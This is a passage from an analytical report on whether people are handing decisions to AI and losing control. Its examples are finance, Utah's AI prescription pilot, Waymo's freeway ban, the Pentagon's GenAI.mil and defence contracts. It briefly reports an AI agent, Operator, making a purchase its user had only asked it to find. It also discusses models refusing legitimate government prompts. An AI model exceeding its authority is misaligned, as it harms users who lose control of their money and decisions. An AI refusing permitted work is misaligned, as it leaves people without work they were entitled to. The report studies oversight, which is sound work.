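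VentureBeat's respondents and the banks that have tightened controls on their agents show that companies don't always respond to better AI by removing human checks. Autonomy may have been rising among individual programmers and small teams while larger organisations hesitated, which would also fit Anthropic's decision to let its Enterprise customers wait. The evidence is too thin to be confident of this. But large organisations matter more to the civilian account, because they employ so many people and other companies depend on them.

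### Staff and profits

A company can take work back from AI more easily if it still employs people who know how to do it, and most companies do. In the Census survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 per cent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3 per cent said AI had increased it and 2.0 per cent said AI had reduced it. Tabarrok notes that the answers were much the same two years earlier. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment over three years.

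Job losses were more common among the organisations McKinsey surveyed. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI said AI had contributed to an overall fall in staff in the past year, and 39 per cent expected a fall in the next year. Such forecasts have been too high so far. In 2025, 32 per cent expected a fall, more than twice the share who later reported one.

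Total employment is an imperfect measure of dependence, since a company could keep the same number of people and let their skills decline. More worryingly, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report cutting jobs because of it. It found no such link for firms whose workers simply used AI for more of their tasks. If broad use continues to spread, more companies may lose the people they would need to manage without AI. This only weakly supports the civilian account's claim about dependence, because so few firms have reached that point.

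Software built by agents may be another source of dependence. Nearly a third of respondents in the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues said their organisation had decided against buying a software product because it could build its own with programming agents. That frees a company from one supplier, but if its staff don't understand the software, they may need agents to repair it too.

So far, though, companies that hold back don't appear to lose much. In 2026, 37 per cent of McKinsey's respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before, even though more organisations were using agents. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, a gain that a company could forgo and survive. These forecasts date from no later than early 2026, and programming agents have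 improved a lot since then, so the pressure to delegate may already be stronger than they imply.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that firms that use AI more broadly tend to perform better commercially. Delegation might have helped them outperform competitors, as the civilian account requires, or successful firms might have had more money to spend on AI. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to follow similar firms over several years, some that kept human approval and some that gave it up, and see which lost customers.

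## Decisions handed to AI in finance, medicine and transport

A wrongly refused mortgage, a harmful prescription or a car that drives into a road crew is harder to undo than a programming mistake. The civilian account predicts that AI will gradually take over decisions such as who gets a loan, what to prescribe and how to drive. This has already happened on a large scale in transport, where Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs thousands of driverless taxis. The documented cases in finance and medicine are narrower.

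### Automated decisions in finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator. Three-quarters of the firms were using AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning that the AI made a range of decisions but people were supposed to oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2 per cent of all uses were fully autonomous.

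These figures are shares of AI uses, not of decisions. A fraud filter that checks every card payment at a large bank counts as one use, and so does a program that sorts complaints at a small insurer, so fully autonomous systems might make far more than 2 per cent of the decisions. The number of these systems could also grow even if their share stayed the same, because firms expected their median number of AI uses to rise from 9 to 21 within three years.

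Firms gave 16 per cent of their uses of AI the highest of three ratings for importance and 62 per cent the lowest. The ratings reflected factors such as how many customers were affected and the possible effect on the firm's finances. A system with a low rating could therefore make a mistake that ruined a single customer.

Most of this AI was of an older, more limited kind. The most common type, at 32 per cent of uses, was *gradient boosting*, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. A lender can use it to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, but the model can't read her emails or move her money. *Foundation models*, the general models behind today's chatbots and agents, made up 17 per cent of uses, and firms gave 12 per cent of those the highest rating for importance. So only about 2 per cent of all uses were foundation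 models with the highest rating. Older kinds of AI accounted for roughly seven in eight of the uses rated most important.

Algorithms have long traded without human approval, but they typically follow a narrow strategy within limits set by the firm, such as buying a share on one exchange and selling it on another where the price is slightly higher. A general model could instead read the news, assess the economy and choose its own trades. This new kind of delegation would be harder to test in advance, because nobody can list everything the model might react to. The volume of algorithmic trading does not show how often firms let general models trade this way.

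One danger with general models is that many firms may rely on the same few. In the Bank of England's survey, outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of all the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18 per cent. If thirty funds used the same model to interpret interest-rate announcements, a single error might lead all thirty to sell at once. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the AI Consortium, a forum of regulators and firms, planned to report later in 2026 on this kind of market contagion, on agents, and on the use of AI in credit and trading.

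The 2024 survey predates most of today's agents. A fourth edition was due in 2026, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* described it as under way. Global evidence suggests that agents have spread since then. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes an industry moving from older machine learning towards generative AI and agents. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, says four in five firms use AI at some level and that agents "have crossed into the mainstream". But it also describes a "deep execution gap" between early experiments and use across a whole institution.

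*Agents of Change* (2026), a report from the British technology trade body techUK, documents live uses of generative AI and agents in fraud detection, capital markets, insurance and payments. It lists human oversight at scale among the problems that firms are still working on. But neither report's headline findings measure how many decisions AI makes without approval, so they aren't comparable with the 2 per cent figure from 2024. Autonomy in finance may have risen a lot since then, but public figures do not yet show it.

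Dependence on AI is another concern. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, lists "collective forgetting" as a key risk, where staff forget how to step in manually when a crisis requires it. Unlike the imaginary wholesaler, which no longer had its planners, these firms would still have their staff, but the staff would not know what to do. The survey records this as a worry and does not measure how many firms have lost the skill.

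### Payments by AI agents

An agent that can pay for things makes a different kind of financial decision, because it acts for a customer instead of a bank. The UK government's plan lists such payments as an emerging use. Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy her running shoes. In a cautious design, the payment works like this:

1. The customer says what she wants and sets a limit, such as one pair of shoes for no more than £100, by Friday.
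2. Her bank or card company issues a digital token that works only within that limit. It may also restrict the token to certain shops.
3. The agent chooses a pair. It then shows her the basket and waits for her to confirm, unless she has agreed in advance that it may buy without asking.
4. The shop submits the token, and the bank checks the amount, the date and any signs of fraud before it pays.

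The token is a better safeguard than the instruction because the bank's software enforces it whatever the agent does. An agent that misunderstands the customer might buy the wrong shoes, but it can't spend £1,000. If she gives the agent her card details instead, she relies mainly on it to follow her instructions. OpenAI's Operator failed to follow instructions when it bought something its user had only asked it to find. The confirmation in the third step would have prevented that purchase.

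Liability is less clear. Payment law generally protects customers from payments they did not authorise, so a bank will usually refund someone whose token a thief has stolen. But the customer in this example authorised the agent to spend her money. If it buys boots instead of shoes, the bank can say that the payment was valid and that her complaint is with the shop or the agent's developer. A clear record of what she asked for would help settle the dispute, especially if she never saw the basket.

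Small spending limits also do little to contain a mistake that many agents make at once. If a million customers each let an agent spend £100 a week, the agents could spend up to £100 million a week in total. A fake shop that fooled one agent might fool every agent running on the same model, without any payment exceeding its limit. Banks would have to look for patterns across customers, as they already do with card fraud. They could still stop the payments, so this would be an expensive failure rather than a loss of control.

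### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, and physicians review the AI's work in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments.

| Patients | What a physician does | What happens if the AI makes a mistake |
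|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued | The physician can stop it before the patient gets the drug |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | The physician can correct it, but the patient may already have used the drug |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Nobody may notice unless the case is in the sample or the patient complains |

This is an unusually clear case of rising autonomy, because the human check gets weaker while the condition and the list of drugs stay the same. A doctor approves the 100th patient's prescription, but the 101st patient gets one that no doctor has seen. The civilian account predicts this weakening of human checks.

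Like the insurer's reviewers, the physicians should catch common faults but could miss rare ones. If the AI made a particular dangerous mistake with one patient in a thousand, there would be a 61 per cent chance that none of the first 500 patients would be affected. The AI could therefore pass both stricter stages and still have a fault that would harm a hundred of its first 100,000 patients. The harm would usually be mild with acne creams, but the same schedule would be much too short for a drug that could kill people.

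Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the pilot in other ways. It relaxes some rules for Nolla for twelve months, starting when the company makes the AI available to customers. Nolla may offer only the service in its written proposal, and all the parties must sign any change to that proposal. The company can't use the small print to escape liability for medical harm that the AI causes. This removes one attraction of delegating to AI, since the company can't pass the cost of the AI's mistakes on to patients.

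Still, Utah has let AI make a more important type of decision than it had allowed before. Bruce notes that another company's AI could already renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. When a prescription is renewed, a doctor has normally made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has already taken it. For a first prescription, the AI decides whether the patient needs the drug at all, though Utah started with a condition for which mistakes are unlikely to be serious.

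Depending on how the pilot goes, the state could add more conditions, extend the agreement or let it lapse. If it lapsed in 2027, acne patients could go back to seeing doctors, because doctors will have kept treating acne during the pilot. The pilot shows that a government is willing to loosen human oversight by rule, but it is much too small to make anyone dependent on AI.

### Waymo's scale and safety

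Driverless taxis carry more serious risks, because a mistake at speed can kill someone at once. Passengers may choose the destination, but nobody in the car approves its turns or braking. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. In November 2025, California enlarged the area where Waymo's cars could operate, and CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported over a million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County alone.

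The growth in rides reflects wider adoption, since each car already drove itself in 2023. The larger service area and permission to use freeways granted the cars more autonomy by letting them make decisions in places where they previously could not. The decisive step, removing the driver, came well before 2024, since Waymo began its public service in Phoenix in 2020.

The cars have a good safety record. Waymo's figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82 per cent below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95 per cent lower. The comparison adjusts for where the cars drive and for injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

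*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, because companies must report many minor ones that ordinary drivers ignore. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

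The institute was less satisfied with the government's ability to monitor these cars. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. If one company has ten crashes in a million miles and another has ten in ten million, the official records show ten crashes for each. The institute's president said the system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Human oversight is therefore weaker than it needs to be, since the government could require companies to report their mileage.

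### The freeway ban in California

Waymo's safety comparison leaves out freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the cars kept driving into construction zones where people were working. That month, a Waymo also tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

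*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported in July that Waymo had already stopped and restarted its freeway rides once that year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the recall documents that record the later incidents. A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company can often correct by updating the software.

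| Date in 2026 | What happened | Driverless freeway rides |
|---|---|---|
| May | Waymo's cars drive into construction zones | Waymo pauses them |
| June | Waymo files a recall report that describes more than a dozen such cases | Still paused |
| Late July | Waymo updates its software | Rides resume, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 9 November | Waymo records 11 more incidents in closed lanes | Rides continue |
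| 11 November | The DMV restricts Waymo's permit | Banned in California |
| By 17 November | Waymo says it is evaluating its performance | Waymo pauses them in its other markets too |

The DMV could enforce its order only in California. Waymo's own pause also covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo continued to offer rides on city streets and kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. It was working with state officials to resume freeway service, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. To get its permission back, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

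The ban shows that a regulator can take authority back from a widely used AI system. The regulator acted two days after the last three incidents, despite Waymo's record on city streets and although the company reported no collisions or injuries from any of the 11. The civilian account's claim that nobody can stop the process is one of its weaker claims, because here a state agency restricted the market's best-known company without waiting for a death.

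But while people could stop the cars throughout, correcting the fault was harder. After the first pause, which lasted about ten weeks, Waymo put its cars back on freeways with software meant to handle construction zones better. By October they were entering closed lanes again. When Rivers reported on the new recall at the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy other than keeping its cars off freeways. It had fixed a separate fault, in which its cars failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to, before filing the recall for that fault.

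The first pause also fits the civilian prediction that organisations will withdraw authority only briefly after a failure, repair the AI and carry on. The second may turn out the same way, but it was less than four weeks old in early December, and nobody yet knows whether the ban will last months or years. If Waymo returns with a fix that works, this will look like ordinary safety engineering. It would be more worrying if officials restored its permission without good evidence because too many people wanted the service back.

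### The cost of taking authority back

The freeway ban caused passengers little trouble because most could take a slower route or find a human driver. That made it an easy test of whether handing driving to AI can be reversed. A harder test would be banning driverless taxis from the streets of a city where they had replaced most taxi drivers and many residents had sold their cars. The state would still have the legal power to impose the ban, but doing so would leave people unable to get to work.

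Such a ban might also make the roads more dangerous. On Waymo's figures, each million miles that moved from its cars to human drivers would lead to about three more crashes with injuries. A government could have good reasons to leave the cars on the road despite a known fault, as long as the fault did less harm than human drivers would. Good performance can therefore create dependence even without lobbying. This supports the civilian account, although it assumes that human driving is the only alternative. A city with several driverless taxi companies could suspend one and rely on the others if they didn't share the fault.

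Regulators have been expanding what AI may do while giving themselves more ways to intervene. In April 2026, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules allowing larger driverless vehicles for freight and public transport. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can now tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area and expect it to comply within two minutes. Such controls work only if the cars can still move. Barmann reports that disabled Waymos were probably partly to blame for heavy traffic in San Francisco on 4 July, and that the mayor then asked for new rules on large events and emergencies.

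On balance, officials are giving AI more authority over serious decisions, but in limited grants that they can still withdraw. Waymo gained access to more territory and to freeways, then lost access to the freeways. Utah first let AI renew prescriptions, then let it write first prescriptions for one mild condition. This fits the civilian account, in which delegation starts with a series of steps that each look safe. It also fits a future in which humans keep control, since a careful government would introduce AI in much the same way. The ease of the freeway ban slightly favours the second possibility. The evidence is weak because dependence takes years to develop in the civilian account, so an early ban would be easy there too.

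Utah and California also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Nolla's permission ends after twelve months unless Utah extends it. Waymo kept its access to California's freeways until the DMV intervened after a second run of incidents. Expiry dates are a simple protection against gradual loss of control, because they force someone to decide again while people can still do the work. They protect less if renewal becomes a formality. Utah's first decision on extending Nolla's agreement should come in late 2027.

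## AI platforms for military and civil-service staff

Governments also use AI for their own paperwork, and one of the largest programmes is military. On 9 December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models. The launch announcement from its Chief Digital and AI Office, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (CDAO, 2025), presented Google's Gemini as the first of several models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude would have joined too, but the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms.

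The platform is open to about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. They can enter sensitive information but nothing classified. Other systems run commercial models on classified networks. In September 2026, a senior official said the Pentagon would also put the most capable models on its secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

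### Office work

Most of the reported uses are ordinary office tasks. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, mentions job descriptions and annual reports to Congress. He says staff can draft a report in five hours instead of 200. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) describes a navy recruiting office that built a personnel database in three months instead of several years.

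These savings are officials' own estimates. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* points out that the Pentagon has published no error rates. An office that spent another 40 hours checking a report's sources would still save 155 hours, but Michael's figure of five hours leaves little time for such checking.

Some of the paperwork has more serious consequences than a job description. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* reports that staff use AI to draft "staff estimates", which set out what an operation would require. The user should review each draft before submitting it, but if they missed an error in the amount of fuel needed, for instance, troops could run short.

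### How many people use it

Officials have given conflicting figures for daily use. In June 2026, Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, told the conference Harper covered that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and about half a million used it nearly every day. Mazol's account is more plausible, because CDAO (2026) also described its June total of 1.6 million as people who "have used" the platform. By his figures, about one in six people with access use it nearly every day.

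Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reported that the total was already close to 1.7 million in early July, so the platform seems to have gained few new users over the summer. But two days after Mazol spoke, Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a much higher figure. Weekly users can't exceed total users, so at least one official was wrong or was counting something else.

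Managers have pushed staff hard to use AI, though the Pentagon's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, called the growth "organic". On launch day, staff who logged in saw a pop-up message that read "I want YOU to use AI", and DefenseScoop reported that people in one army office wondered whether hackers had sent it. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, says employees are "pressurized to use it". In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), another official says staff could not bring in work they hadn't run through AI at least once. The number of users therefore partly reflects pressure from managers.

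### Eleven sessions per agent

On 10 March 2026, Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff build an AI agent by describing in ordinary language what it should do. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, suggests using it for routine jobs such as drafting award nominations and turning a large project into a checklist. Breaking Defense reported that by mid-April staff had built over 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions. A session is one person using one agent once. That is an average of about eleven sessions per agent over five weeks.

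The typical agent probably had fewer sessions. According to Breaking Defense, a popular agent may have thousands of sessions a week, while a specialised one may have only one in total. If 100 popular agents each had 2,000 sessions a week, they would account for a million sessions over five weeks, leaving 100,000 for the other 102,900 agents, or about one each. Most of those remaining sessions could be people trying out agents they had just built.

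Use may also have peaked early. An official put the current rate at about 180,000 sessions a week, which is below the average of 220,000 a week implied by 1.1 million sessions over five weeks. About 1.3 million people were on the platform by then, so 180,000 sessions a week is roughly one for every seven users.

The number of agents therefore shows that many people tried the tool, but it doesn't measure how much work they handed over. The number itself is also uncertain. In June, CDAO claimed "hundreds of thousands" of agents, but a week later its head, Cameron Stanley, said there were more than 100,000 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

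These agents also can't do much on their own. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, built one that wrote a news briefing every morning. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, he explains that it couldn't email the briefing to anyone, including him. It could draw on public sources and files he uploaded, but it couldn't access the department's email or shared documents. A person had to transfer each result to the next step, which kept the agent's autonomy low whether or not anyone intended it.

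### What was available to whom

The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* said that all 3 million personnel could now create agents. Six months later, an official told Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no programming access, no way to build agents and no link to an email inbox. The official paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

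The complaint about agents can't be true of the whole platform, since staff had built at least 100,000 of them and the GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to make more in July. The official may have worked in an office without the tool, or may have been used to Claude and not considered a chatbot with saved instructions an agent. Schaeffer's experience supports the complaint about email. He also says the Pentagon had released an *application programming interface* (API), which lets other software use the models, but users often couldn't connect to it.

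| Feature | Who could use it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | All 3 million personnel, from December 2025 | Unclassified work only |
| Agent Designer | Officially the same people, from March 2026 | Agents couldn't send email or open internal files when Schaeffer tested them |
| API | Some developers, during 2026 | Frequent connection failures, and one official had no access in September |
| ChatGPT and Grok | Users of the platform, from 31 August 2026 | Unclassified work only; ChatGPT began with chat, files, projects and customised versions |
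| Models on secret and top-secret networks | Nobody through GenAI.mil as of September 2026 | Planned |

Adoption was therefore high, and millions of people could talk to a good model. Many could also save instructions for it, but few had an agent that was allowed to act on the department's systems.

### Catching up with companies

Michael described GenAI.mil as an attempt to catch up with "what's basic in the commercial world". He had good reason to present the Pentagon as a leader, which makes the admission more credible. It is evidence against the military account's prediction that armed forces give new AI models more autonomy than companies do, and give it sooner.

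Other evidence supports him. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the platform eight weeks after commercial customers got it, although the January strategy had set a limit of 30 days. Work on a military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). An OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July, but it arrived at the end of August.

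The delay was more serious in programming, where companies have given agents the most freedom. In a request for proposals that MeriTalk dates to 19 February 2026, the Pentagon admitted that its programmers lacked standard access to AI coding tools. It called such tools "commonplace in the commercial sector", according to DefenseScoop. By then, experienced users of Claude Code often let it work without approving each step.

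CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) argues instead that the Pentagon is ahead of most large private companies in putting AI to use, though its author, Joshua Marcuse, concedes that it doesn't lead in every respect. The Pentagon launched the platform 54 days after the order to build it, and received Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, the day of its public release. Marcuse works for Google's public-sector business, which supplied both the platform and the model, but few companies have offered AI to 3 million people so quickly. The speed and scale of adoption don't test the military prediction, however, because it is about autonomy.

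The same-day release suggests that the delay in getting new models may soon disappear. Computing power could then become the main limit. Stanley told the September conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because the Pentagon doesn't have the capacity to run it all.

None of this shows that the armed forces are behind in targeting or air defence, because an army could give its clerks a year-old chatbot and still allow its missile batteries more autonomy than any company would.

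### Civil-service platforms

USAi is the US civilian counterpart of GenAI.mil. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, opened it in August 2025. USAi lets agencies try several companies' models for chat, programming and summarising documents. Like GenAI.mil, it mainly helps staff produce text and code. The GSA also signed agreements in 2025 for Google and other companies to sell agencies AI tools at a discount, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026).

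Federal agencies disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses of AI in 2025, 70 per cent more than the year before. Rogelberg cites a Brookings Institution analysis in which five large agencies accounted for over half of the reported uses and eleven small ones for 2 per cent. Brookings blamed slow adoption on a shortage of capable staff, risk aversion, purchasing difficulties and low public trust. Civil agencies don't appear to be ahead of the Pentagon in adopting AI.

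But some of their uses affect people more directly. The Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to predict misconduct by new inmates and assign their security levels. A wrong score could put someone in a much harsher prison. Staff at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, used ChatGPT to flag federally funded diversity programmes. They cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and air-conditioning system. People still decided to cancel the grant, but their involvement offers little protection if they accept the AI's labels without question.

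Some governments elsewhere let computers decide cases without an official. Since 2017, Germany's Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to assess a return entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. The law requires that the software select enough returns at random for officials to examine in full, that officials review the returns it marks as risky, and that they be able to pick out others themselves. Like the samples taken by the insurer's reviewers, the random checks can miss rare faults.

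Australia's "Robodebt" scheme had much weaker checks. Between 2015 and 2019, it looked for overpaid welfare by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a student claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing, then worked for six months. Averaging would make it look as though she had earned money while claiming, and she could receive a demand for a debt she didn't owe. The government wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people before it abandoned the method and repaid them.

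Robodebt used a fixed formula and German tax offices rely largely on written rules, so neither case involves handing decisions to a modern AI model. But both show that civil services let software decide cases years before soldiers had a chatbot to draft their reports. Australia could withdraw Robodebt without much trouble, but it took years to do so because officials defended the scheme, not because they depended on it.

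### Is clerical AI in a defence ministry evidence of an arms race?

The Department of War strategy lists GenAI.mil under "Enterprise", separately from its "Warfighting" projects, and officials closer to the work give reasons for using AI that any company would recognise. Glassman says the Pentagon lost good people through a resignation programme while the war with Iran added to its workload, and that AI helps those who remain. One could still count GenAI.mil as evidence for the arms-race pathway, because a military owns it and its leaders talk about a race. The January strategy uses the phrase "AI arms race", and Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, also described a "race" when he argued for moving fast.

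GenAI.mil's purpose is mostly civilian, because the Pentagon would probably keep the platform even if China gave up office AI. It would still have to write its reports for Congress (about 1,400 in 2020), and it would still be short of people to write them. Fear of China may, however, have led the Pentagon to launch the platform sooner.

Any dependence on AI would also resemble civilian dependence. If the Pentagon later struggled to manage without AI, the likely cause would be a lack of staff and tools to do the work, rather than the risk that an enemy would exploit the delay. In June 2026, CDAO gave three days' notice that it was moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto GenAI.mil and ending support for the old version. The wholesaler did something similar on a larger scale when it dropped its old software.

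Even so, GenAI.mil is only slight evidence for the civilian account. A defence ministry would probably buy office AI if either account were right, or if humans were going to keep control, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Counting GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users as military AI use would make the arms race look far more advanced than it is, while counting them as civilian use would exaggerate how much authority people have given away.

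Office AI matters more when the paperwork it handles is a safeguard. The Pentagon is testing agents on parts of its "authority to operate" process, the security approval that software needs before anyone can use it. Edwards reports that approval can take up to two years, and Stanley thinks AI could do many of the compliance tasks. In October 2026, the Pentagon also announced a pilot that will use AI to manage the classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

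An AI system that drafts a security file for an official to check saves time at little risk. If it approved other AI systems without anyone reading the file, an error in office software could put a faulty AI system into a weapon. A ministry that is short of staff and afraid of its rival would have both a civilian and a military reason to allow that.

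## Defence contracts with the leading AI companies

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned military use of its AI models. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the company had rewritten its rules so that its existing work with the Pentagon could go ahead, after confusion about whether that work broke the rules. In February 2026, OpenAI signed a contract to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

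Other frontier AI companies also moved towards defence work. According to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026, US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to let its AI be used for surveillance or weapons.

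The Pentagon's AI contracts were small at first. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, it awarded about $670 million to some 320 companies, or about $2 million each on average (Fortune, 2024). A second Fortune article (2024) described much of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests. In July 2025, Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI each won a contract worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Together, the four contracts are worth up to $800 million, more than the earlier awards to all 320 companies, though this is the most the Pentagon may spend, not what it has paid.

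### What the contracts buy

The Intercept sued under freedom-of-information law and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, about these contracts. All four companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also became advisers to the Pentagon, which goes well beyond selling it software.

| Company | What the Pentagon gets |
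|---|---|
| All four, from July 2025 | Access to the company's best models, prototypes, advice on AI strategy, forecasts of AI risks, and staff for simulated crises |
| Google | Also briefings on how US adversaries use AI, seminars on responsible use and, from 2026, use on classified networks |
| OpenAI | Also use on classified networks from February 2026, with company engineers who can work inside military commands |
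| xAI | Also use on classified networks from 2026 |
| Anthropic | The shared terms only, because it refused the follow-up deal |

The Pentagon may brief the companies on its missions and plans, and the companies tell the Pentagon what their next models will probably be able to do and what might go wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told The Intercept that this arrangement is a conflict of interest. She thinks the companies' forecasts stress risks that suit them, including "a purported AI arms race".

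Her objection matters for the military account, in which even a mistaken belief in a race can do harm. Under its contract, Google sells AI to the Pentagon and also briefs it on rivals' AI. That doesn't mean Google has exaggerated anything, and the Pentagon can check Google's claims with its own intelligence services.

OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 has a section on "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The Google and xAI documents have no such section. Its absence is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

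### "Minimal refusal rates"

Commercial AI models refuse some requests for safety reasons. One of the released documents describes special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a government lawyer confirmed this document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. The Pentagon says the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI. The February contract has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. The Pentagon evidently wanted a model that rarely refuses, but the documents don't show that it got one.

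A government agency can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An army analyst who asks how a roadside bomb works also needs an answer. But refusals can also stop a reckless or unlawful request that nobody else has noticed. If the model seldom refuses, officers and lawyers have to catch those requests themselves, and they may be in a hurry.

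### Agreements for classified networks

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. The German broadcaster DW listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle. The announcement allows "lawful operational use" and lists "decision superiority" as an aim.

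Less is public about these agreements than about the contracts of 2025. The Miami Herald reported that the Pentagon didn't disclose the payments and that some of the companies had yet to sign formal contracts. It also reported that hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, partly because they would have no way of knowing about harmful uses. One company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026).

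### The dispute with Anthropic

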